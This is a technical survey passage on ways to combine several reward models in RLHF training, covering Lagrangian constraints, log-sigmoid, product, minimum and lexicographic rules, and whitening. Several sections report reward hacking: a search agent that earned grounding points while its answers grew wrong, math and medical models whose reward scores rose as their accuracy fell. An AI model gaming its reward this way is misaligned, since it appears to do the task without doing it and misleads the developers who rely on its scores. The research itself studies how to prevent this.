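Bounds on the multipliers m₁ and m₂ can rule out a solution. In the example with helpfulness and correctness, the ξ-PPO solution had weights of 1.67 and −0.83 relative to a weight of 1 on closeness. No values of m₁ and m₂ between −1 and 1 give those ratios, because the negative multiplier raises the weight on closeness. The developer would have to rescale the rewards first.

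### Results on the dialogue task

Moskovitz and colleagues trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. They had used ten initial runs to locate the proxy points, so they matched the tuning budgets by also using ten runs each to choose the fixed weights for ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest reference scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. ξ-PPO roughly hit both thresholds, while the intent score drifted above its threshold under μ-PPO, which may explain the difference.

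All-PPO kept both scores below their thresholds but had a lower reference score. It rewards and limits the same scores, and in one run the multipliers and scores swung widely throughout training. The team attributes the lower reference score to this instability.

Lowering the thresholds by 10% made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower reference score. With thresholds 10% higher, the algorithm put too little weight on staying close to the starting model and pushed both components past the point where they were useful. Thresholds set at the joint proxy point also did better than thresholds set at the two separate proxy points.

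When the team trained ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, ξ-PPO remained more stable. This stability is its practical advantage over tuned fixed weights, which suit only a particular length of training. A constrained run can also go on too long, but its multipliers adjust when a score moves away from its threshold.

The experiment doesn't settle whether changing the weights during training helps in itself. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that it does, because training with multipliers fixed at their optimal values isn't guaranteed to reach the solution. In the example with the risky question, however, a fixed weight of 0.85 worked, because with the KL penalty each set of weights has only one best policy. Freezing the multipliers at their final averages and training again would test the suggestion on real models.

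A high reference score also didn't guarantee a good reply. In one sample conversation, a speaker said they had really wanted to get into New York University. The human replied with sympathy, but the ξ-PPO model's reply was "What did you do?"

### Searching for thresholds in a single run

To avoid the ten preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds during training. They used Nelder-Mead, a search method that needs scores but no gradients. With two components, it keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy toward the thresholds, and the team then measures the reference score. The method replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the new pair is the best so far, the method tests another pair further in that direction. If the new pair is poor, it tests one closer to the midpoint,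 and if that also fails, it shrinks the triangle toward the best pair.

The search gave strong reference scores in one run of 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million steps for ten tuning runs and a final run. It stopped at a local maximum of the fitted surface in one example and found the global maximum in another.

Few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so one of the first three had a fair chance of being good. The team started the search near the untrained model's scores because random starting points led to thresholds that no policy could reach. Each pair could use at most an eighth of the training steps. With ten components, the method would need eleven sets of thresholds just to begin, but a run could evaluate only eight if each used its full allowance.

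Both ways of finding the thresholds require a reference score. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings. A developer who can collect enough ratings could also use them to decide when to stop an ordinary training run.

### Safe RLHF

In the same month, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constraints to separately trained reward models. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

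The rankings for helpfulness trained a reward model, and the rankings for harmlessness trained a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful answers. A Bradley-Terry model alone would leave the zero of the cost scale arbitrary, so the team added the safety labels to its loss:

−log σ( s · C(x, y) )

C is the cost, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. This term pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so a threshold of zero has a definite meaning. A threshold on an ordinary Bradley-Terry score has no such meaning. A developer can calibrate a threshold for a particular model and set of prompts, but a new mix of prompts could shift the average score without any change in quality.

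The team then maximized average reward while holding average cost, plus an adjustable margin, at or below zero. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Human judges also preferred the final model for helpfulness. But each round included new preference data and newly trained models, and later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

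The team tested the multiplier more directly by comparing the constrained run with runs that used seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the constrained run, according to GPT-4's judgements. In theory, some fixed weight should match the constrained solution, so the gap suggests either that the best weight lay between the ones the team tried or that the route taken during training affected the result.

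Dai, Pan and colleagues originally applied the constraint to every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they constrained the average cost instead. A policy can meet this average constraint even if some of its answers fail seriously. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 8, the average is −1 and the policy satisfies the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average constraint.

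Later researchers kept the basic design. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends it to multimodal models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the published reward and cost models to test a new algorithm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It estimates one multiplier from a small set of prompts, then uses the combined score to select among the model's answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of several complete answers worked best among the inference-time methods tested and came close to methods that retrain the model.

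### When a reward stays put but quality moves

A threshold controls a component's score, but many policies of different real quality can have the same score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, encountered this problem when they used ξ-PPO as a baseline. They trained three reward models, of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on labels from a gold model with 8 billion parameters. They located the proxy point in several runs and used the most conservative estimate as the threshold.

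ξ-PPO held the smaller model's reward near the threshold, but the gold model's score kept changing. Answer lengths also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method. The team concluded that the reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins.

Their own method addresses the reward model's errors more directly. It predicts which tokens would be plausible in the reward model's training data and assigns a very low value to the rest. In one setting, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only plausible tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained implausible ones. The method had the highest gold score with all three reward models.

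This is evidence against relying on a threshold alone, though it comes from a team testing a rival method. The test used only one reward model, so it doesn't show how ξ-PPO handles overlapping components. The team also replaced the hyperbolic tangent with simple clipping because the multipliers moved too slowly in its shorter runs. Some of the drift in quality could come from unstable multipliers rather than the threshold.

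### Several constraints with GRPO

GRPO's normalization complicates the use of multipliers. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compare normalizing the weighted sum with normalizing each component before adding, as GDPO does. If the algorithm normalizes the sum, changing one multiplier also changes the sum's standard deviation, which rescales every component. This rescaling does not change the components' proportions within a group, but it does change how much each group counts, so it can shift the overall balance between rewards.

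The researchers first tested both versions in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Each kind of violation was allowed in at most 1% of cases. When the sum was normalized, violations fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. This fits the way GRPO cancels a component's weight when only that component varies within a group. When each component was normalized separately, violations rose toward the 1% limit and training was more consistent between seeds.

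In the next test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned routes for a simulated car. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required the car to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction at least 99% of the time. The table gives an overall score between 0 and 1, and any serious violation reduces a scene's score to zero.

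| Method | Real scenes | Harder synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, sum normalized | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, components normalized | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned fixed weights, components normalized | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints, sum normalized | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, components normalized | 0.774 | 0.516 |
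| Constraints with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Every version with fixed weights scored lower than the model had before reinforcement learning. All three constrained versions improved on the real scenes, but the version that normalizes the sum ended slightly below the starting score on the synthetic scenes. The best constrained GRPO model stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of the real test scenes. A threshold applies only to the scenes used in training, so a policy can miss it on harder ones.

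In the third test, models solved grade-school math problems. The main reward favored short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer.

| Qwen2.5 model | GDPO with fixed weights | Constrained GRPO, components normalized | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% correct (297 tokens) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3B | 77.0% (330) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
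| 7B | 76.8% (127) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

The comparison on the smallest model is the most informative, because constrained GRPO was 8.3 percentage points more accurate than GDPO with answers of almost equal length. The larger gain at 7 billion parameters came with answers twice as long, so it partly reflects a different balance between accuracy and brevity.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing each component also changes the original Lagrangian. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) learns one multiplier for each spending limit and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation for this reason. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct impaired speech, normalizes the reward and the constraint separately. The multipliers keep moving until the measured averages reach their thresholds, so normalization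 has less effect on whether a policy meets its constraints than on which of the policies that meet them training finds.

These three tests used simulators and written rules, and each constraint limited a failure rate, which a developer can understand without a reference score. For example, a developer can require 99% of routes to avoid collisions, but has no comparable way to decide that helpfulness should average 3.2. Thresholds are therefore much easier to choose for safety rules and formats than for general quality.

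### Convergence only on average

The usual proofs for Lagrangian training guarantee that the policies and multipliers converge when averaged over the whole run. They don't guarantee that the final policy is close to the solution. Li, Ju and Shroff show why with a simple game in which one number, x, moves to increase the product xy while another, y, moves to decrease it:

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

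The solution is x = y = 0. If x and y update at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outward. With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. A policy and a multiplier can spiral in the same way as each adjusts to the other, which appears to have happened in the All-PPO run.

Developers normally release the last policy. To release the average instead, they would have to keep many versions and pick one at random for each conversation. Li, Ju and Shroff propose updating the policy and multipliers with a prediction of the next gradient, which damps the circling. They prove that the last policy then reaches the solution if training can set the probability of every answer freely. For a neural network, which can't do that, they prove only that the last policy gets near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors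 and the limits of what the network can represent.

### Whether constraints remove double counting

Constraints remove one form of double counting. Suppose a developer working on the risky-question example accidentally includes the safety score twice, each time with a threshold of 0.8. The multipliers on the two copies still sum to 0.85, so the policy does not change. With fixed weights of 0.85 each, the two copies would have a total weight of 1.7 and make more than 99% of answers careful.

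The duplicate can still disrupt training. Both multipliers respond to the same shortfall, so their total moves twice as far at each update. With η = 2, the share of careful answers keeps swinging between about 65% and 95%. It averages 80% over a long run, as expected from the proofs, but the final policy could be far from that average. Halving the step size solves the problem.

The multiplier also partly corrects for overlap between a constraint and the main reward. If the helpfulness model gave careful answers an extra 0.3 points, the safety multiplier would settle at 0.55 instead of 0.85. If it gave them an extra 0.9 points, 83% of answers would be careful even with the multiplier at zero. A minimum threshold can't bring that share down to the required level, but an equality constraint could, with a slightly negative multiplier.

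A flaw that the components share is different, because the constraints apply to scores that include the flaw. In the earlier example, each component is the sum of a sound part and 0.3 times a shared flaw, such as a bias toward confident language. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, the sound parts are independent, and every component must rise by 1 point while the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model.

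| Number of components | Rise in each sound part | Rise in the flaw | Flaw's share of each component's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 9 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 45% |

The flaw's share is the same as it would be with equal fixed weights. Raising the flaw helps the policy meet every constraint, so it is still the most efficient way to increase the scores. The thresholds only limit how much the flaw grows. With fixed weights, it keeps growing as the KL penalty weakens, but with constraints it can't rise by more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points, however many components there are.

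A developer who can measure the flaw can constrain it separately. Holding confident language at its starting level would force all nine sound parts to rise by the full point. The policy would then have to move further from the starting model, to a KL divergence of 4.5 instead of 2.5.

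## Combination rules other than a sum

A constraint on averages can't stop individual answers from failing badly. Another remedy is to change how each answer's component scores combine. In a sum, a very high score on one quality can offset a very low score on another at a fixed rate. Other rules require a larger gain to offset the same loss, or allow no offset at all. Not all of them handle overlapping or noisy components well.

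### A search agent that earned points for conduct

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives the details of the tool-using agent that sacrificed correctness for conduct points. It was a 4-billion-parameter model that searched for answers, and its reward was

R = F1 + w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions

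F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer. Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The penalties cover the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The agent could earn the grounding points and avoid the penalties even if its answer was wrong.

At step 500, the agent got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but the agent got only 19.9% of the questions right. Training collapsed around step 1,302, when outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that new weights would only move the problem, because the agent could always earn some mix of conduct points without a right answer.

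His solution was a smooth version of a gated reward:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding and penalties)

With the gate, a completely wrong answer earns nothing for conduct, and a perfect one earns 73% of its conduct points. The gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so a wrong answer after twenty redundant searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. In later tests, a run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, while a run with F1 as the only reward collapsed at around step 600. The sum may therefore not have caused the collapse in the run that used it. The earlier fall in accuracy, while the reward was still rising, is better evidence against the sum.

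Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, saw a faster version of this in mathematics. With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. They kept the sum but moved weight toward components that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 60.7% accuracy on three tests, compared with 37.5% with fixed weights and 55.9% before training, but its format compliance was 70%, compared with 94% with fixed weights.

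### Deriving the log-sigmoid rule

Wang and colleagues, who trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, derive a rule from a definition of what training should achieve. Let G mean that a judge considers a response good. The ideal policy would write what the starting model writes when its response happens to be good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

π(y | x, G) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y)

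Training with a KL penalty of strength β produces the exponential tilt π_ref(y | x) · exp(u/β), up to normalization, where u is the reward. If u = log P(G | x, y), then setting β to 1 gives the reference policy conditioned on G, and other values of β raise P(G | x, y) to the power 1/β.

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as σ(r − r_ref), so the reward should be

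u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

Subtracting the reference score also cancels the arbitrary offset of each prompt, which would otherwise distort any nonlinear rule.

The slope of this function is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the response loses to the reference. The slope is 0.55 for a response that beats the reference 45% of the time, but only 0.01 for one that beats it 99% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on improving whatever still scores poorly.

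With several qualities, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(x, y) = Σ log σ( r_k(x, y) − r_k,ref(x) )

The log-sigmoid rule still adds scores, but the sum now measures whether a response is good on every quality. Of Wang and colleagues' two responses, one has win rates of 90% and 90%, and the other has 45% and 99%. They tie under a raw sum because adding raw scores multiplies the odds, and both products are 81. The log-sigmoid rule multiplies the probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so training favors the first by about 1.8 to 1.

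The rule has no nominal weights, so a developer adjusts the balance between qualities by changing the references. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner.

### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on prompts from a helpfulness dataset, using many strengths of KL penalty. They compared the log-sigmoid rule with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying nine weightings for the sum and reporting the best. A response won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median response on both qualities.

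The log-sigmoid rule won more often than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model, and also in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. It already had an advantage close to the starting model, where overoptimization had barely begun, so the advantage there probably came from requiring both qualities. The advantage grew much larger further away, where the raw sum led to overoptimization. Each response's two scores were also more often similar under the log-sigmoid rule.

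The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because a win required both qualities, which is also the rule's goal. The larger reward model used as the evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the two training rewards, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such an evaluator can miss errors it shares with the training rewards.

A later test was less favorable to the log-sigmoid rule. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several transformations of the same reward. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the starting model. The log-sigmoid rule raised that to 47.6%, about level with the starting model, and the plain sigmoid σ(r − r_ref) raised it to 70.8%. The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit but no lower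 one, and Fu and colleagues argue that a reward needs both to keep PPO's value network stable. They did not test combinations of rewards.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

The product is correct only if the judgements on different qualities are independent given the prompt and response. Wang and colleagues stress that this allows qualities to correlate across responses. For example, helpfulness and correctness can rise and fall together from one answer to the next, provided that the answers themselves account for the correlation. A halo effect violates the independence assumption, because a judge who happens to like a response will mark it up on both qualities.

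Two identical reward models break it completely. Both stand for the same judgement, so if a response is good with probability p, it is good on both with probability p. The rule calculates p² instead. The double counting survives, and it can reverse a preference:

| Response | Helpful | Safe | Good on both | Score with helpfulness included twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.41 |
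| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6² × 0.8 = 0.29 |

B is slightly more likely to be good on both qualities. With a second copy of the helpfulness model, the rule favors A by 1.4 to 1.

A shared error compounds in the same way. If a confident tone leads two models to rate a response at 0.7 instead of 0.5, its combined score nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49. Unlike with a raw sum, the damage is limited, because two copies that both give a response 0.95 have a combined slope of only 0.1. Duplicates therefore matter most when responses are near or below the reference.

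Without the independence assumption, the separate probabilities only set limits on the probability that a response is good on every quality. With two qualities at 0.9 each, that probability is between 80% and 90%, so the product, 81%, can't be far off. With nine qualities at 0.9 each, it is between 10% and 90%, and the product is 39%. The result depends more on the assumption as a developer adds components. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the dependence between rubric criteria as a graph instead of assuming independence.

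Under the log-sigmoid rule, an error that lowers one component's score changes a response's probability by a larger factor than an equal error that raises it. Suppose a response deserves a score 3 points above the reference. With β at 1, an error of +3 makes the response only 5% more likely than it should be, while an error of −3 makes it about half as likely. In a raw sum, either error would change its probability by a factor of 20. A policy trained with the log-sigmoid rule therefore gains little from inflated scores above the reference.

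### A rule from the economics of utility

Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and that the first units matter enormously. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply this idea, formalized as the Inada conditions, to rewards. With the settings they chose, the transformed score is

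u(r) = log(1 + r − τ) if r is above the threshold τ, and 2(r − τ) otherwise

One experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a transformed harmlessness score and the raw helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model then compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, so more than half of those comparisons were ties. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering. Removing the logarithm made little difference.

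This rule penalizes a low score more heavily, but a high score elsewhere can still make up for it. An answer 3 points below the harmlessness threshold loses 6 points, which 6 extra points of helpfulness would cancel. The threshold was also a raw score of 0, which can be strict on one prompt and lenient on another because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using reference responses.

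This rule also counts duplicate models twice. A second harmlessness model would raise the penalty below the threshold from 2 points to 4 for each raw point. Noise has a larger effect below the threshold, where the rule doubles each error, than above it, where an error that raises a score from the threshold to 1 point above it adds only 0.69.

### Products and criteria that must all hold

A product of scores serves the same purpose as the log-sigmoid rule. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. Suppose the three possible molecules score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two properties. No weighted sum with positive weights ranks the balanced molecule first, but the geometric mean does, because it gives that molecule 0.4 and the others 0. *C-MORAL* argues that trade-offs between drug properties usually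 have this shape.

A geometric mean also double counts, because including one of two properties twice raises its exponent from 1/2 to 2/3. A single score wrongly set to zero makes the whole reward zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for ranking lists of items, prevents this by giving every score a small positive minimum. The paper notes that the geometric mean still doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

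*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, using a reward that summed points for separate criteria. The model's score on this kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly stated the need for emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers tested what each reward encouraged by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the score changed.

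| Edit | Sum of criteria | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Merely rewording an answer changed the scores by about 1 point. Under the sum, deleting the key advice therefore barely lowered the total score, while naming an item raised it considerably.

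Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, so strict grouping isn't the only way to reduce the problem. ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric. Both scores were better than the sum's, but the first was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

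A duplicate criterion can't change whether its group passes, because requiring the same thing twice is no harder than requiring it once. But ProRubric gives each group the total weight of its criteria, so the duplicate still increases the group's weight. Noise becomes a bigger problem as groups grow. If a judge checked ten criteria separately and made independent errors on 5% of them, a perfect answer would pass the group only about 60% of the time. ProRubric has the judge give one verdict per group, which avoids multiplying errors this way.

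### Taking the minimum

The minimum is the simplest rule that prevents compensation, because only the lowest component counts. It also avoids double counting exact copies, since the minimum of a, a and b is the minimum of a and b. In the earlier example, the lowest probability is 0.5 for response A and 0.6 for response B, however many copies of the helpfulness model the developer includes.

When the combined reward is the lowest score, near copies of a reward model do more harm than exact copies. Suppose an answer deserves the same score on helpfulness and safety, and each reward model makes independent errors of the same size. With one model for each quality, helpfulness has the lowest score half the time. With two helpfulness models, it has the lowest score two thirds of the time, so helpfulness regains some of the extra influence it would have in a sum.

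Coste and colleagues used the minimum to combine reward models for a single quality. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that it is one extreme of a softer rule:

R = −T · log( average of exp(−r_k / T) )

As T approaches zero, R approaches the minimum, and as T grows, R approaches the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, R equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2T, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues also tried. Under this softer rule, adding an exact copy of a reward model has the same effect as lowering its score by T · log 2, or about 0.35 points when T is 0.5.

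The main weakness of the minimum is its sensitivity to noise. An error that lowers one score can determine the whole reward, although an error that raises one score can lift the minimum only as far as the next lowest score, which makes inflated scores hard to exploit. If nine components each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that deserves the same score on all nine gets a minimum about 1.5 points too low. Hahami and colleagues note that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are correlated, because it ignores every score but the lowest.

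Taking the minimum also requires comparable scales. Two models of helpfulness can share a scale, but a raw helpfulness score of 3 cannot be usefully compared with a raw safety score of 1. Converting each score to a probability of beating a reference would make the comparison meaningful.

A median protects against a single bad score, but near-copies of one scorer can determine the result. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) gives the example of two near-identical scorers and one independent one. The median always comes from one of the pair, so the third scorer adds nothing.

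### Strict priority and Llama 2's switch

A lexicographic rule ranks outputs by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that maximize a first reward, then a second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. They proved that the algorithms converge to such policies. The rule has no weights that overlap could distort, and if the first two rewards are identical, the second has no effect on the ranking.

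With trained reward models, however, exact ties almost never occur. An answer with a safety score of 0.9731 would beat one with 0.9730 even if the second were far more helpful and the difference in safety scores were pure noise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes this as part of the definition of lexicographic order, where an infinitesimal gain on the first priority outweighs a large gain on the second. If the second component were a near copy of the first, it would settle the remaining ties and leave the third without influence. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness before helpfulness in language models, describes fully optimizing the first before starting on the second as infeasible and approximates the order with preference pairs instead.

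Meta had already used a cruder form of priority. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, with scores from 0 to 1. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged for a risky topic or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

The safety and helpfulness models both started from the same kind of chat model, and each was trained partly on the other's preference data. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model picked the preferred answer 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Adding their scores might well have counted safety twice, which the switch avoided by using only one score at a time.

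The rule's weakness was its safety-score threshold of 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of unsafe responses scored above it. On untagged prompts, those responses received only a helpfulness score. A small error near the threshold could also replace a safety score of 0.149 with a helpfulness score of 0.9. The rule didn't always rank safe answers above unsafe ones either, since an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would beat a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

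*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a more tolerant threshold. It sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion outright or only partly meets two, so a single borderline verdict can't erase the reward.

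## Ways to discount what components share

Most rules for combining scores give a near copy of a component some influence of its own. A developer can instead remove the shared part before combining the scores, as ArmoRM does by subtracting the verbosity score from every other head. This works for an overlap the developer has already identified. Whitening removes all correlations between the scores at once, whatever their cause. Rubrics need other methods because a rubric can contain dozens of criteria and each prompt can have its own rubric.

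### Whitening during training

Olaleye and colleagues built whitening into a training algorithm called WAS-PO. At each step, the algorithm standardizes every reward over the whole batch of outputs, which gives each output a list of advantages â with one entry per reward. It then updates a running estimate of the correlation matrix:

Σ ← 0.99 Σ + 0.01 C

C is the correlation matrix of the current batch. The main experiments had only 32 outputs per batch, so C is noisy and the running average smooths it. The drawback is that an old correlation takes 69 steps to lose half its influence. Finally, the algorithm multiplies the advantages by Σ^(−1/2), adds the results using the chosen weights, and standardizes the total over the batch. Before that last step, the total is

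wᵀ Σ^(−1/2) â

This applies the chosen weights to decorrelated components, which is one of the three possible meanings of a weight. The result is still a weighted sum of the original advantages, but with weights v = Σ^(−1/2)w instead of w. Some entries of v can be negative even when every chosen weight is positive.

### When whitening reverses a reward

With two rewards, the condition for a negative weight takes a few lines to derive. Let the chosen weights be a and b, with a larger than b, and let the correlation be ρ. The weighted sum splits into a part that depends on the sum of the two advantages and a part that depends on their difference:

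a·â₁ + b·â₂ = ½(a + b)(â₁ + â₂) + ½(a − b)(â₁ − â₂)

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated. Whitening divides the first part by √(1 + ρ) and the second by √(1 − ρ). Collecting everything that multiplies â₂ gives the new weight on the second reward:

v₂ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

As ρ rises, the two advantages differ less and whitening magnifies their difference more. The lighter reward enters that difference with a minus sign, so its weight eventually turns negative. This happens when (a − b)²(1 + ρ) exceeds (a + b)²(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

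ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold correlation is 0.80. For weights of 1 and 0.3, it is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights of 1 and 0.3 become 2.94 and −2.01. Equal weights never change sign, because a − b is zero.

Correlations this high are common among rated qualities. In HelpSteer2's human ratings, for example, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94. With that correlation, whitening flips the sign of the lower-weighted reward whenever its weight is less than about 70% of the other's. If that reward is correctness, the policy gets a higher reward for being less correct at a given level of helpfulness. As ρ approaches 1, training depends almost entirely on the difference between the two scores, and for two near-identical reward models, most of that difference could be noise.

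Olaleye and colleagues prove that a nearly identical pair of rewards behaves the same way no matter how many other rewards are combined with it. Near copies also make whitening harder to estimate. The bound on the estimation error grows with the inverse cube of the correlation matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which approaches zero as two rewards become identical.

### How WAS-PO performed

In the tool-calling experiments, accuracy had a weight of 1, format 0.5, length 0.3 and structure 0.2. In the table, training reward is the weighted total averaged over the whole run, and the held-out figures are accuracy scores on new prompts.

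| Rewards | Training: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Held-out: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Also length | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Also structure | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, and it led in all ten pairs of runs. With two rewards it was 1.5% lower and trailed in all seven pairs. The higher training reward did not improve accuracy on held-out prompts. Held-out scores were about equal with three rewards, and WAS-PO was 0.03 behind with four, although only two runs had held-out scores. GRPO, which does not correct for correlation, matched or beat GDPO on held-out accuracy with two and four rewards.

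These comparisons can't isolate the effect of whitening, because WAS-PO also normalizes over the batch, while GDPO normalizes within each prompt. The team tested a version that normalizes over the batch without whitening, but only with two rewards. On the same three seeds, that version scored 0.965, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO. WAS-PO therefore probably scored lower than GDPO because of the normalization.

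At the average correlations, WAS-PO gave length a weight of −0.15 with three rewards, and gave length and structure weights of −0.06 and −0.26 with four. The training reward counts both positively, so applying the intended weights can't explain the gain. With four rewards, every other reward required at least some credit for accuracy, and most of the gain came from more answers earning that credit (87.1% under WAS-PO and 83.3% under GDPO). WAS-PO puts relatively more weight on accuracy, which may have helped. Tiny differences in length may also have had too much influence under GDPO, which scales them up when all the answers to a prompt meet the accuracy requirement.

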